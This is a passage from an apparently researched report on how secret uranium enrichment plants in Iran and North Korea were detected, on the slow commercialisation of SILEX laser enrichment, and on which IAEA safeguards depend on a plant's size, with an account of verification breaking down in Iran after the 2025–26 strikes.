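The three governments had known about the site "for several years" without telling the IAEA. The officials said that such a construction site could have had many uses at an early stage, and that they wanted to wait until nobody could deny its purpose. They said they had been sure of Iran's intention from the start, but they gained high confidence that the building was for enrichment only in 2009, according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* in the magazine Arms Control Today. Obama had learned of the site before he took office. Iran then found out that others knew. On 21 September it wrote to the IAEA, in very vague terms, that it was building a new pilot plant, and the three governments brought their briefing forward.

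Nobody has officially disclosed how they found out. The American talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, state that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the plant.

IAEA inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges yet. The plant matched the detailed information they had received from member states. Iran said it had decided to build at Fordow in the second half of 2007, so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. The agency was not satisfied with this account, because commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and the member states that had supplied information dated the design work to 2006.

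The dates mattered because of the rule on early reporting that the Board had tightened in 1992. Iran had accepted the tighter version in 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old 180-day deadline. President Ahmadinejad said that Iran had given 18 months' notice and deserved appreciation. The IAEA held that no state can drop such a commitment unilaterally, so the report was about two years late even by Iran's own dates. By then, Iran was the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that was not applying the tighter rule. The rule made the concealment of Fordow a clear breach, though it was not how others had found the plant.

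The agency also told Iran that the episode lowered its confidence that there were no other hidden plants. Iran replied that there were none.

### Yongbyon and Kangson

Outsiders did worst at detecting enrichment in North Korea. Reports that the country was pursuing centrifuges had circulated since 2002. In 2008, Wood and colleagues noted reported traces of highly enriched uranium on documents North Korea had handed over, but no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In 2010, North Korea showed one to visitors.

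On 12 November 2010, North Korean hosts at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed a modern centrifuge plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues. The plant had recently been completed and was supposedly making low-enriched uranium for a reactor. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker wrote that he was not surprised that the country had an enrichment programme, but was "stunned by the size and sophistication" of the plant. North Korea had built it "unnoticed by the world", in the words of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*, at the site in the country that outsiders watched most closely. Intelligence agencies may have known more than they let on, but no government has publicly claimed to have found the plant first.

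North Korea had got there so quickly that many analysts suspected it had practised somewhere else. The leading candidate is a site near Pyongyang called Kangson, or Kangsong. According to *Revisiting Kangsong* (Albright, 2018), the first information came from a defector who had worked near the site, but not at it, and who told South Korea about it. South Korea passed the information to allied governments by about 2016 without judging whether it was true, and several of them began their own analyses.

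Albright made the suspicion public in May 2018, against the wishes of some governments and without knowing the exact location. A team at the Middlebury Institute led by Lewis then found a large building with a security perimeter that fitted the name. Commercial images show empty fields there in May 2001 and construction by April 2002, so the building was visible for about 16 years before anyone outside government publicly singled it out. Montgomery credits the site's probable discovery to a physical trace of the plant, while Albright puts the defector first. Both accounts could be right if the defector's tip told analysts where to look and the trace then made them more confident.

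Albright stressed he did not know whether Kangson was an enrichment plant, and governments disagreed about it. In August 2018 the IAEA described the buildings as "not inconsistent with" one but said it could not confirm anything without access, and its inspectors have still not been inside. Open-source analysts studied the question for years without settling it, until the agency's director general called activity there "relevant" to the nuclear programme, according to NK News' *More clues surface about site*. In June 2026 he referred to "enrichment facilities at Kangson and Yongbyon". A later IAEA report found indications that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, had begun operating in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

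Analysts recognised the next plant much faster. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the IAEA had been following a new building at Yongbyon since construction began in December 2024, because it resembled the two enrichment plants already known. In June 2026, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inside a new plant. The agency matched them with its satellite images and concluded that this was the building, less than two years after construction began (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA*, 2026). A familiar design is easier to recognise, though the analysts were also watching a complex they had studied for decades.

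| Plant | Construction, where dated | When outside governments knew or suspected | When it became public | State of the plant by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Under way by 2002 | From about 2001 | August 2002 | Unfinished, began operating in 2007 |
| Fordow | 2002–04, resumed 2006 | "Several years" before 2009 | September 2009 | Advanced, no centrifuges installed |
| Yongbyon, first plant | Recently completed in 2010 | No official account | November 2010 | Finished |
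| Kangson | Began 2001–02 | By about 2016 | May 2018 | Reportedly active for many years |

### What gave the plants away

Nobody identified a centrifuge plant by outside observation alone in any of the four cases. At Natanz, analysts had images of a very large excavation, but they also had purchase records and, if Suskind is right, a source in the supply network. At Fordow, they could watch the construction but waited years before they were confident they could prove its purpose. The building at Kangson stood in plain view, but people had no reason to look at it until they heard a defector's story. Tarmiya in Iraq had already shown that a plant can be visible without being understood, and centrifuges made this more common because their buildings were smaller and gave fewer hints about what went on inside.

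On the whole, this supports Kemp's view that centrifuge plants are hard to detect by their physical traces. It is weaker evidence that a secret programme will succeed. Both Iranian plants came to light before they enriched any uranium, because intelligence services had other ways of learning about them. The chance of exposure, p in the first section's sketch, had come to depend less on the plant's size and more on how many people, suppliers and documents a programme involved.

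Montgomery's argument fits Libya well and Iran reasonably well, since twenty years passed between Iran's first blueprints and the start of operations at its main plant. (Some of that delay was political, since Iran suspended enrichment during negotiations in 2003 and did not resume until 2006.) It fits North Korea less well. According to Albright, Western governments tracked the country's purchases fairly closely and could tell from them that a programme existed and roughly when it was growing, but not where the plants were. Montgomery argues that North Korea avoided many of the problems that had slowed Iran and Libya because it chose a better design and moved quickly to make the parts at home. He also thinks governments could have used its early foreign orders to constrain the programme if they had handled the intelligence better. He points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium,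 so Khan's help did not bring forward its first bomb. But enrichment has since become an important part of its arsenal, and in June 2026 Kim claimed that the country's capacity to make weapon-grade material had more than doubled in five years.

North Korea also had less to lose from exposure than Iran did. It had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon before outsiders saw its centrifuges, which it chose to reveal in 2010. Detection could no longer deter it from getting the bomb, although the location of its plants would still matter to anyone negotiating their closure.

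Evidence of purchases and reports of secret sites can also mislead. Western officials took an Iraqi order for metal tubes as a sign of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets. In 1999 American inspectors visited Kumchang-ni, a suspected underground nuclear site in North Korea, and did not find the nuclear facility they had feared. CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites that visit as a reason for caution about Kusong, which South Korea's unification minister named in March 2026 as a third North Korean enrichment site. Since inspectors cannot go there, the claim may stay unresolved for as long as Kangson did.

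None of the known cases tests the most worrying part of Kemp's thesis, that a state could build a secret plant entirely by itself. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all started from Khan's designs, and Iraq's centrifuge effort floundered until disaffected German engineers helped it. Montgomery would say this is because governments that want a bomb quickly tend to distrust their own industry and look for shortcuts. But programmes without foreign suppliers may also be the ones that outsiders have not found. The known cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

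This record cannot give a detection rate either. Outsiders found three of the four plants here without the owner's help: Natanz, Fordow and Kangson. If they had a 75 per cent chance of finding any given plant, three discoveries would imply that they missed about one. If the chance was 25 per cent, they would have missed about nine. The higher number is hard to believe, since defectors talk, governments fall and their files come out, and no state has surprised the world with a weapon made in a plant that nobody had suspected. But a government that built a plant and never used it, or stopped halfway, might leave no such evidence. When a reporter at the White House briefing on Fordow asked how many secret nuclear facilities Iran had, the officials gave no number, and one said only that they would keep looking.

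## 1970s to 2026: laser enrichment, forecast and reality

Centrifuges spread largely because Pakistan obtained a stolen design and passed it on. Laser enrichment, which uses lasers instead of spinning machines, is a better guide to how a new method arrives, because people have been predicting it since the 1970s. The industry sometimes calls it the third generation, after diffusion and the centrifuge. Supporters promised smaller plants that would use less power, the same qualities that worried critics. By December 2026, nobody had built a commercial plant.

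The United States government began its own laser programme in the early 1970s. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a private company that the government had originally created to lead American enrichment, abandoned the programme in 1999, after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts this history in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016).

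By then USEC had a second laser project. In 1996 it had bought the rights to evaluate and develop SILEX, a process that the Australian company Silex Systems had been working on since 1992. The United States wanted a replacement for its diffusion plants, so it made a treaty with Australia to allow the transfer. In 2003 USEC decided that SILEX was also too expensive to commercialise and went back to centrifuges. Acton writes that few people even in the nuclear industry took much notice when General Electric bought the rights in 2006.

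### A private invention becomes a state secret

In June 2001 the US Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified "certain privately generated information" about SILEX. The notice is a few lines long and does not identify the information.

The government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all information about nuclear weapons and related subjects as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, regardless of who produced it. A private citizen who sketched a bomb design on a napkin could in theory have to surrender the napkin, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Before SILEX, officials had not used this power on information from outside government for more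 than twenty years, and some later accounts say they had never done so. Under rules the Department of Energy adopted in 1998, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary could decide to classify such information, and the department had to give public notice. SILEX was the first case under those rules.

The owners did not object, and a department official described the process as "non-adversarial". Critics had called the power unconstitutional, but no court had ruled on it, and this case would not lead to a ruling because the owners were willing. It is therefore still unclear how far the power would reach if an inventor resisted or was an AI system.

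Classification probably made SILEX harder to copy, but it covered only one company's process. It could not stop scientists elsewhere from working on lasers, as some had already done.

### South Korea and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its state nuclear research institute had used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium in 2000. The government said it had known nothing about the experiments at the time. It had found out about them while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had come into force there that February.

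The agency reported that the scientists had made about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to a high level. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of a significant quantity. In November 2004 the Board of Governors expressed serious concern that South Korea had not reported the work, but it did not refer the country to the Security Council.

Iran disclosed its laser work less willingly. In May 2003 the exile group that had publicised Natanz the year before named another site, Lashkar Ab'ad, and inspectors visited it in August. Iran said it had no laser enrichment programme. The Board then gave it until the end of October to account fully for its nuclear work, and on 21 October Iran admitted that it had been experimenting with laser enrichment since the 1990s, using uranium it had never reported. It had also run a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, which it dismantled in May, the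 same month the exiles named the site.

Iran may not have lost interest in laser enrichment. In 2010 it said it had the technology but would not answer the IAEA's questions about the claim, according to the Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches*. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security, which had identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant, published satellite and other open evidence that the programme might still be active, according to the National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* The same article reports that the IAEA has also attributed a secret laser programme to Iraq.

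As far as published accounts show, outsiders did not find either laboratory by detecting physical signs of it. South Korea's government chose to cooperate, and the protocol's wider reporting rules brought the experiments there to light four years after they ended. In Iran, inspectors needed a tip about where to look and then considerable diplomatic pressure. A laboratory that handles grams of uranium is hard to notice, so the two cases are a weak test of whether outsiders would notice a production plant. Neither country is known to have built one.

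### Two dollars a month

The argument about SILEX became public when General Electric and its partner Hitachi decided to commercialise it. In 2009 their subsidiary, Global Laser Enrichment, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, to build a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. It had planned to apply by the end of 2007.

Francis Slakey, a physicist at Georgetown University, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, argued against a licence in a 2010 opinion piece in *Nature*. They estimated that cheaper enrichment would save an American household no more than about $2 a month. They weighed this against the danger that a cheaper, smaller technology would be "easier to steal and easier to hide", as Cohen put it in UC Irvine's *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. Cohen thought it was the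 right time to control the technology because only a few countries could then build a laser plant.

The estimate of savings holds up well. Enrichment accounts for about 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and reactors supply roughly a fifth of American power. Even free enrichment would take only about 1 per cent off the cost of generating the country's electricity, or a dollar or so off a monthly bill of $100. Slakey and Cohen's figure is slightly higher because they allowed for growth in nuclear power. Acton also concludes that consumers would gain little, because the most expensive supplier sets the market price of enrichment and a cheaper producer would keep most of the savings.

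The other half of their argument, about the risk, is harder to quantify. Some critics expected the secrets to leak eventually, as the secret of the atomic bomb had. Others thought leaks hardly mattered, because a profitable American plant would show other governments that the method worked and was worth pursuing. Cohen added that some countries avoided nuclear power because they disliked depending on American, European or Russian fuel. If they could enrich their own uranium cheaply, they might choose nuclear power and end up with a plant that brought them closer to a bomb they had never planned to build.

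Supporters argued that the technology was too difficult for most governments, and that General Electric had a good record on export controls and a strong financial interest in keeping the process to itself. The process might also be badly suited to making weapon material, though Acton wrote that nobody could reach a definite conclusion on this without classified information. He also argued, against the critics, that if the United States refused a licence, Silex Systems might try to take its process to another country, and it was not clear that Washington could prevent it.

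### Who should assess the risk?

In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to change its rules so that every application for an enrichment licence would include an assessment of the risk to nonproliferation. The society did not ask for a ban and, according to its own publication, took no position on SILEX itself. The Federation of American Scientists, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and several members of the House of Representatives wrote in support of the request.

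Others made the same request about this one plant. Peter Weiss and John Burroughs, lawyers who campaign for disarmament, sent theirs to the State Department. Their letter, Weiss and Burroughs (2010), cited a July press report that the NRC was standing by its decision not to carry out an assessment. According to the blog Law in Action, Physicians for Social Responsibility and others asked again shortly before the licence was due, and the director of the physicians' group called laser enrichment a possible "undetectable stepping-stone" to a secret weapons programme.

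The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had at first sounded open to the idea. After meeting Slakey and Cohen, he told a radio interviewer that the plant was unlike those the commission had licensed before, and that the commission might need to "make sure we've got the right approach". But the commission refused the physicists' request. It said that such assessments would not usefully inform its decisions, that the law did not require them, and that existing rules already dealt with the risk. It saw its role in nonproliferation as checking how the company protected classified information, and left the rest to the executive branch.

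The executive branch did not do it either. Acton's chapter, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concludes that the government "did not even try" to weigh the benefits of SILEX against the risks. Global Laser Enrichment said it had worked with the State and Energy departments and with independent experts, so officials had thought about safeguards and secrecy. But nobody in government published an overall judgement of whether the world would be safer with or without the plant.

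The company had written its own assessment of SILEX and kept it private. An outside expert who was allowed to read it reported its main finding, that the greatest obstacle to the technology's spread was its "significantly greater technological difficulty" compared with centrifuges. He said the document was seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. Acton told The National Interest that this was "not a serious assessment" and compared it with the nearly two hundred pages the Energy Department had produced on an earlier nuclear plan. He did not oppose SILEX and thought a proper study might well favour it.

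### Would anyone notice a laser plant?

Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told the physicists' society that SILEX would be easy to conceal. In August 2010 an official of Global Laser Enrichment said SILEX plants would have detectable signatures, but she did not say what they were. She had good reason to withhold them, because a public list would have shown a government hiding a plant which signatures to suppress. But without one, outsiders had to rely on the word of a company with a licence application pending.

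In 2016 Ryan Snyder, a physicist who studies arms control, published a proliferation assessment concluding that a laser plant capable of making weapon material could be small and hard to find. Because the details of SILEX are classified, he modeled the process from open information, without performance data from a real plant. His assessment was still much fuller than anything the regulator or the company had made public.

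The IAEA was poorly prepared for any laser plant, hidden or declared. The agency said in a report that its experience was "very limited" because no declared laser enrichment plant was operating under its safeguards. It also called its guidelines for the technology obsolescent and said that too few of its staff understood it. The United States could have helped by letting inspectors practise on SILEX, but its list of facilities open to the agency explicitly excluded the company's laser development work, so the secrecy meant to stop the process from spreading also kept inspectors from learning to recognise it.

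### The plant that nobody built

The NRC issued the licence on 25 September 2012, three years after the application. Michael Goldsworthy, the head of Silex Systems, called it "a seminal moment in the history of the nuclear industry". A company spokesman expected a decision within months on whether to build, according to World Nuclear News' *Laser enrichment one step closer as licence issued* (2012).

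When Acton's chapter appeared more than three years later, the company had still not decided, and the Wilmington plant never went ahead. Low uranium prices stalled it, according to CSIS's *SILEX*. General Electric and Hitachi eventually gave up their shares in Global Laser Enrichment. Silex Systems now owns most of the company, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, owns the rest.

The project revived after the Energy Department offered the company its stocks of depleted uranium, left over from decades of enrichment. Many of them are at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government used to run a diffusion plant. The company now plans to use lasers to extract the remaining uranium-235. Demand for fuel has also grown. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050 and imports more than 70 per cent of its enriched uranium.

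In May 2025 GLE started a large-scale demonstration at Wilmington, and announced success that September. World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025) reports that the company says the results give it confidence the process can be deployed commercially. GLE says the demonstration brought SILEX to level 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, which usually means a working prototype in realistic conditions but not yet a proven plant.

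Global Laser Enrichment completed its application for Paducah in June 2025. In late October, World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that Goldsworthy expected a licence early in 2027. The NRC (2026) finished its review in 16 months, two months ahead of schedule, and issued the licence on 30 November 2026. It described the plant as the world's first for commercial laser enrichment. In 2012 the commission had licensed a laser plant with the same capacity and the same 8 per cent enrichment ceiling.

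Global Laser Enrichment has begun to prepare the site but has not taken its final investment decision, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). It hopes to be operating by 2030. In January 2026 the Energy Department gave $2.7 billion in enrichment orders to three other companies and an extra $28 million to Global Laser Enrichment. A competitor, LIS Technologies, plans to spend $1.38 billion on a laser plant at Oak Ridge, the home of K-25, according to ANS's *LIS Technologies to invest $1.38B in Oak Ridge*, and says its plant will be the first in the country.

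Laser enrichment is therefore closer to industrial use than ever, and the old worries about it have returned. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, written in 2026 by Darby FitzSimmons for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group in Washington, says that laser plants may be easier to hide and could shorten the time a state needs to make weapon material. It also says that a secret programme would remain difficult, because it would need rare expertise and equipment. The estimate it gives of how small a plant could be comes from a 2016 study and is not independent evidence.

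CSIS reaches similar conclusions and is more careful about the source of the claims. It notes that independent checks on the company's figures remain limited, and that much of the debate relies on outdated studies of earlier laser experiments. It sees no realistic danger from terrorists but is concerned about states that already have advanced industries, and it names Iran. It asks for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risk, much as the physicists did in 2010.

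### Where the time went

If the Paducah plant opens in 2030, SILEX will have taken 38 years to get from the start of development to industrial use, and laser enrichment as a whole nearly sixty. This is a strong reason to distrust claims that a laboratory result is about to change the world. Forecasters repeatedly got the date wrong, although they knew the technology well and had strong reasons to want it to succeed.

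This history is weaker evidence about how long a secret weapons programme would take, because much of the delay was commercial. USEC dropped SILEX because of its cost, the Wilmington plant stalled because uranium was cheap, and the project changed owners twice. Cost would matter much less to a government that wanted a few bombs, as was the case in Iraq. The wartime United States took less than three years to get from the approval of K-25 to a working plant, because it was willing to pay almost anything. The technical delays would affect a weapons programme too. Whether AI would shorten them depends on how much of the work was calculation rather than building and testing.

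The secret laser programmes are more relevant here, and they also progressed slowly. By 2003 Iran had worked on lasers for about a decade and had a pilot plant that it could take apart within weeks. Over the same period its centrifuge programme progressed to an industrial site at Natanz. This suggests that lasers were the harder route for a government that did not need to make a profit, though Iran may have put more money and people into centrifuges.

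Laser enrichment developed slowly, which gave regulators plenty of time. The Energy Department acted early, classifying SILEX five years before General Electric bought the rights, and the Additional Protocol was ready in time to reveal South Korea's experiments. Governments have published very little on whether a laser plant could be hidden, although they have had since at least 2010 to study the question. They could wait because the technology was repeatedly delayed.

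## Which safeguards depend on a plant's size and visibility

The old worry about laser enrichment is that a plant could be too small to notice. In the NTI commentary, FitzSimmons concludes that satellite images would be less effective against smaller plants, and that safeguards the agency designed for centrifuge plants would have to change. The point about images is sound, but most other parts of verification depend on the government reporting what it has and letting inspectors in, and Iran has largely stopped doing both.

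Verification in 2026 has roughly eight layers.

| Layer | Question it answers | Legal basis | Does it assume a large or familiar plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material accountancy | Is all the declared uranium still there? | Safeguards agreement | No |
| Seals and cameras | Has anyone touched it since the last visit? | Safeguards agreement | No, but inspectors must know the place |
| Design information | What is this plant for, and has it changed? | Safeguards agreement and its detailed arrangements | Not large, but inspectors must understand the process |
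| Inspections and wider access | Does the site match what the state reported? | Safeguards agreement, and the Additional Protocol for other places | No, and very large plants are harder to check in time |
| Environmental sampling | Has anyone handled material here that the state did not report? | Board decision of 1995, and the Additional Protocol | No |
| Satellite imagery | What has someone built, moved or destroyed? | None needed for commercial images | Yes, to a large extent |
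| Trade and open sources | Is the state buying or doing things it has not explained? | Protocol export reports, national export laws, UN sanctions | Less on size, more on familiar equipment |
| Intelligence from states | Where should inspectors look? | None, since states share it voluntarily | Depends on the source |

The agency applies some form of safeguards in 192 states, according to *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by one of its safeguards evaluators. Few of those states get all eight layers. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, told Madden that its work had never been so complex, so technically demanding or so short of money.

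### Checking what a state has declared

Material accountancy does not depend on what a plant looks like. Inspectors check how much uranium went in and how much came out, whether the plant uses diffusion, centrifuges or lasers.

Accountancy also has some value against undeclared plants, because every enrichment method needs uranium, including any not yet invented. If a government took that uranium from its declared stock, its accounts would no longer balance. Otherwise it would need unreported uranium, of which Iraq had a large stock. Inspectors who trace uranium from mines and import records can therefore learn something about a secret plant without knowing where it is or how it works. The Additional Protocol helps by adding mines to what a state must report. But accountancy can only test the figures a state supplies, and Iraq's unreported uranium came to light only after the country lost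 a war.

Inspectors use seals and cameras between visits to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been. This lets them accept most of last month's count and check only what has changed. If the record has a gap, they have to measure everything again and compare the result with records made while nobody independent was watching. A plant's size hardly affects any of this, but a camera is useful only in a building the agency knows about and may enter.

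States must give inspectors design information, the drawings and descriptions of a plant, which inspectors review before they visit and then compare with the building. Under a tighter rule introduced in 1992, known as modified Code 3.1, a government must send the first information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and fuller details as the design develops. The rule applies to plants of any size.

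Unfamiliarity is more of a problem at this stage, because inspectors who do not understand a process will learn less from the drawings. The agency has admitted that its knowledge of laser enrichment is limited. Early notice partly helps by giving inspectors time to learn. Madden similarly argues that the earlier designers of new reactors consider safeguards, the less they will have to rebuild later.

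Inspectors then visit the declared plants, and large ones can be harder to safeguard. In *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) used computer simulations of hypothetical misuse and found that discovering in time that a modern large plant has started making highly enriched uranium is a challenge for international safeguards.

They think instruments that run without an inspector present, combined with remote monitoring, could speed up detection, provided the instruments almost never raise a false alarm. Even an instrument that gave a false alarm on one day in a hundred would produce three or four a year at a single plant, each implying that an innocent operator might be making bomb material. Inspectors would soon be slow to react, or operators would want the instrument removed.

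Large plants are easier to find, but that alone doesn't make them safe. K-25 was impossible to overlook. At a known plant, the difficulty is noticing quickly that the owner has changed what it makes.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

A government hiding a plant will not give inspectors its design drawings. The main legal tool for finding such a plant is the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives inspectors in the 140 states that have both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Once inside, inspectors who know the process can recognise a small plant as easily as a large one, but they first need a reason to go there. The protocol's wider declarations are meant to supply some of those reasons.

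South Korea's case is the best evidence that declarations can reveal even very small-scale enrichment. Satellite analysts would have had no reason to look at its laser laboratory, but the experiments were disclosed through the declaration the protocol required. The government wanted that declaration to be accurate, though, and a government that didn't would have revealed much less.

Environmental sampling depends on whether people have handled nuclear material in a place, not on the size of the building. It can show that a declaration is wrong even when inspectors see nothing odd, as it did in North Korea in 1992. But it works only if someone is allowed in to take the sample.

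The agency can examine satellite images without anyone's permission, which makes them valuable in countries where the other layers of safeguards are gone. But imagery depends more than any other layer on a plant's size and familiarity, because an analyst has to notice a building and have some idea what it is for. Analysts could do both at the newest Yongbyon plant, but for many years could do neither at Kangson. Images are much more useful for identifying suspicious sites than for confirming what they are.

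How well trade records and published information reveal a plant depends less on its size than on how much the state has to buy abroad. Purchases helped analysts investigate Natanz, and Khan's deliveries exposed Libya's enrichment program. Detection also depends on how familiar the equipment is, because export control lists name equipment that officials already associate with enrichment.

This layer has recently weakened for Iran. All the UN sanctions on the country came back into force in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused it of violating the 2015 nuclear deal. A year later Russia and China ended the Security Council's mandate for independent monitoring of those sanctions, arguing that the measures had lapsed under the deal (Reuters, in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026*, 2026). Governments can still enforce the sanctions and share what they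 learn, but without the help of independent UN monitors.

The last layer, intelligence from member states, has mattered in nearly every case so far. The agency has no right to this intelligence, so governments decide what to pass on and when. Three of them knew about Fordow for years before they told the agency. How much this layer depends on visibility varies with the source. Satellites can only help if there is something to see, but a defector or a disgruntled engineer can describe a plant of any size. In 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, an amount that suggests Washington does not think satellites and intercepts are enough. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns in the country confidential.

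Most safeguards that work on plants of any size need the government's consent. Apart from human sources, the only safeguard that doesn't need consent works best on large, recognisable buildings. Human sources can expose a plant of any size, but inspectors can't plan a schedule around them.

### Iran loses the wider checks, 2021 to 2025

Some safeguards end when a state withdraws its consent, as Iran did in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, for the second time, and ended the agency's access to the workshops where it makes, assembles and tests centrifuges.

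Inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants for another four years, and material accountancy there still worked well even though Iran had cut back nearly all other monitoring. When the strikes began in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms.

Inspectors no longer had a picture of the rest of the programme. The agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran owns, so it cannot say whether all of them are at declared plants. It received no early design information for several reactors that Iran had publicly announced. It has repeatedly told its Board that, until Iran applies the protocol, it cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

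There was already a specific reason to doubt that Iran had declared everything. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. Inspectors could still confirm that Iran's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete.

On the same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran agreed to an immediate visit, which inspectors planned for 13 June, but they cancelled it when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. On 22 June the United States attacked three of the sites, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

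If Iran had been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to tell the agency about the Isfahan plant as soon as it decided to build it, and inspectors might have visited the site during construction. Iran might have ignored the rule, as the agency considers it did at Fordow. The case still shows why early reporting matters, because without a rule requiring it, a plant can be legally declared and remain unknown to inspectors.

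### After the strikes

Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August 2025. In October and November they carried out ten inspections there and at an atomic energy site in Tehran. By mid-February 2026 they had visited every declared facility that the strikes had spared at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. The Associated Press report by Liechtenstein (2026), *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, understates this access, describing inspectors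 as having visited only Bushehr since June 2025.

Iran gave inspectors no access to the bombed facilities, the most important sites, and no report on them, although its safeguards agreement requires one "without delay". Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed a resolution asking the agency to report regularly on Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and verification stopped. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, at the start of June and in mid-September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and few people worry about it.

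This has left the agency without continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 Iran's stock had gone unchecked for 17 months. The 440.9 kilograms contain at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that it does not mean Iran has one. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not said what happened to the material.

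It may be under rubble, still in storage, or somewhere else. The agency cannot say which, or whether Iran is enriching uranium now.

### What satellites could not replace

The agency had plenty of useful images of Iran throughout this period. Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, reports in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that images taken after the first strikes showed damage to the three main enrichment plants and a centrifuge factory, and the destruction of the facilities that prepared natural uranium for enrichment. In March 2026 the agency saw from images that the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz were damaged. Later that month it saw severe damage at a heavy water plant that Iran had reported as attacked. Imagery may be enough to answer questions such as whether a building has been hit.

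Imagery was much less useful for answering the questions that safeguards are meant to answer. Early in 2026 analysts saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. They also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow. The agency told its Board that without access it could not confirm the nature or purpose of this activity. Judging from the images, the vehicles at Isfahan could have been moving uranium, bringing in repair equipment or clearing debris. The agency asked to go in and count the material, but Iran refused, saying that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

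The agency knows that the fourth enrichment plant exists, roughly what it is for and which city it is near. But in a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in the tunnels, though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. In February the agency offered to begin by examining only the design documents, at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, but it has not been able to see those either.

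Images can show roads, entrances and craters around a plant like this one. The agency would normally use a drawing and a visit to learn whether the plant holds any centrifuges.

This evidence calls for some caution because it comes from the agency's use of commercial images. American and Israeli intelligence services have better images, along with intercepts and informants, and may know much more about the stock than the agency does. They have not published any such information, and most of the Board's 35 member governments could not check it if they did. That is part of the reason for having an international inspectorate.

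Verification in Iran broke down because other governments bombed its plants, the agency withdrew its staff, and Iran has since refused to let them back into the damaged sites. The plants had not become too small or too strange to verify, which limits what one can infer from the breakdown. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim and not the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran says it will return to full safeguards when conditions allow, and that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. The agency answers that a state's duties under its agreement do not depend on threats going away, and that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out.

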